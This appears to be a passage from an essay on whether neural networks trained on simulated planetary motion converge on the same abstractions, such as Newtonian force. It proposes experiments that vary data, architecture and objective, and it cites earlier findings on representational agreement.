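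This is the best argument for convergence that the experiments don't undermine, and it is strongest for abstractions that shorten a description enormously. When the choice is between 10²⁵ numbers and a few, a learner's memory capacity hardly matters. The argument is much weaker where several summaries are about equally compact. The Keplerian and Newtonian networks were both trained to be accurate, and both found compact descriptions, but one had access to more of the past. The networks that learned group operations didn't differ even in that way, and still learned different representations. Ordinary image classifiers were also trained to be accurate, but only on the pictures in their training set, where a fragile version of "apple" does nearly as well as a robust one.

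Every learner therefore faces pressure to be accurate and economical, but learners differ in what they must be accurate about and which resources they must economise on. One can test how much these differences matter.

### Changing one thing at a time

To separate the explanations, researchers would need to simulate a world with a known, fixed structure while varying the learners' data, architecture and objective. Shi and colleagues list what can differ between two learners: the distribution and amount of data, the type of network, the objective and the training procedure. They also define agreement as the probability that two independently trained networks will pass a given test, so one pair that passes by chance is only weak evidence of agreement.

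A good world for this purpose would have several planets around a star, heavy and close enough to disturb each other's orbits. Newton's law would then hold exactly and ellipses only approximately, whereas both were exact in the earlier simulations. The researchers could first train one standard network 20 times from different random numbers, to measure how much the results vary when only those numbers change. They could then try two alternatives for each of the following, keeping everything else the same.

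| What changes | Standard version | Alternatives | What a drop in agreement would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data** | Positions seen from above | Directions in the sky seen from one planet; dips in the star's brightness as planets pass in front | The earlier agreement came from shared data |
| **Architecture** | Transformer with a long memory | Transformer with a short memory; recurrent network | It came from a shared design |
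| **Objective** | Predict the next position | Fill in a missing earlier position; judge whether two planets will come close | It came from a shared task |

This takes 140 networks, 20 for each of the seven versions. If nearly all of them represented force and used it when learning something new, then shared data, design and task would explain the agreement poorly, and the structure of the world would explain it much better. Each kind of data would have to contain enough information to work out the forces, or a network's failure to represent force would show only that it couldn't observe them.

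Existing experiments have filled in parts of this table. Liu and colleagues varied the length of the memory. Vafa and colleagues compared five types of network on an imaginary walk along a row of five squares. All five always predicted a legal step, but they differed when retrained on new tasks that depended only on the walker's current square. On a scale where 1 is perfect, an older type of recurrent network scored 0.78 for treating different routes to the same square alike, and the transformer scored 0.48. Shi and colleagues proved that in a simple mathematical model, two learners with different objectives and enough data will agree on the order of distances but not on the distances themselves. Their tests on trained networks that didn't meet the proofs' assumptions contradicted several of their predictions.

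The researchers would have to measure more than similarity. If a formula can recover force from a network's activity, the information is there, and the retraining test of Vafa and colleagues shows whether the network relies on it when it generalises. A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposed a related test, which trains one network on another's answers and checks whether the two then generalise in the same way. The researchers should also train the standard network in a second world, where gravity weakens with the cube of the distance. If the measurements still indicated an inverse-square law, that result would have to come from the network or the measurement method.

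Changing one thing at a time can miss effects that appear only when changes are combined. A long memory helped the Keplerian network partly because its data were noisy, and with perfect data the advantage might disappear. To catch such effects, the researchers would need to train networks on all 27 combinations of three kinds each of data, architecture and objective. That would take 540 networks in total, which is practical if they are small. The researchers might find that force appears with every kind of data and every objective, but only in transformers with a short memory. The law of gravity would still be just as objective, but whether a learner used it would depend on how much of the past it could remember.
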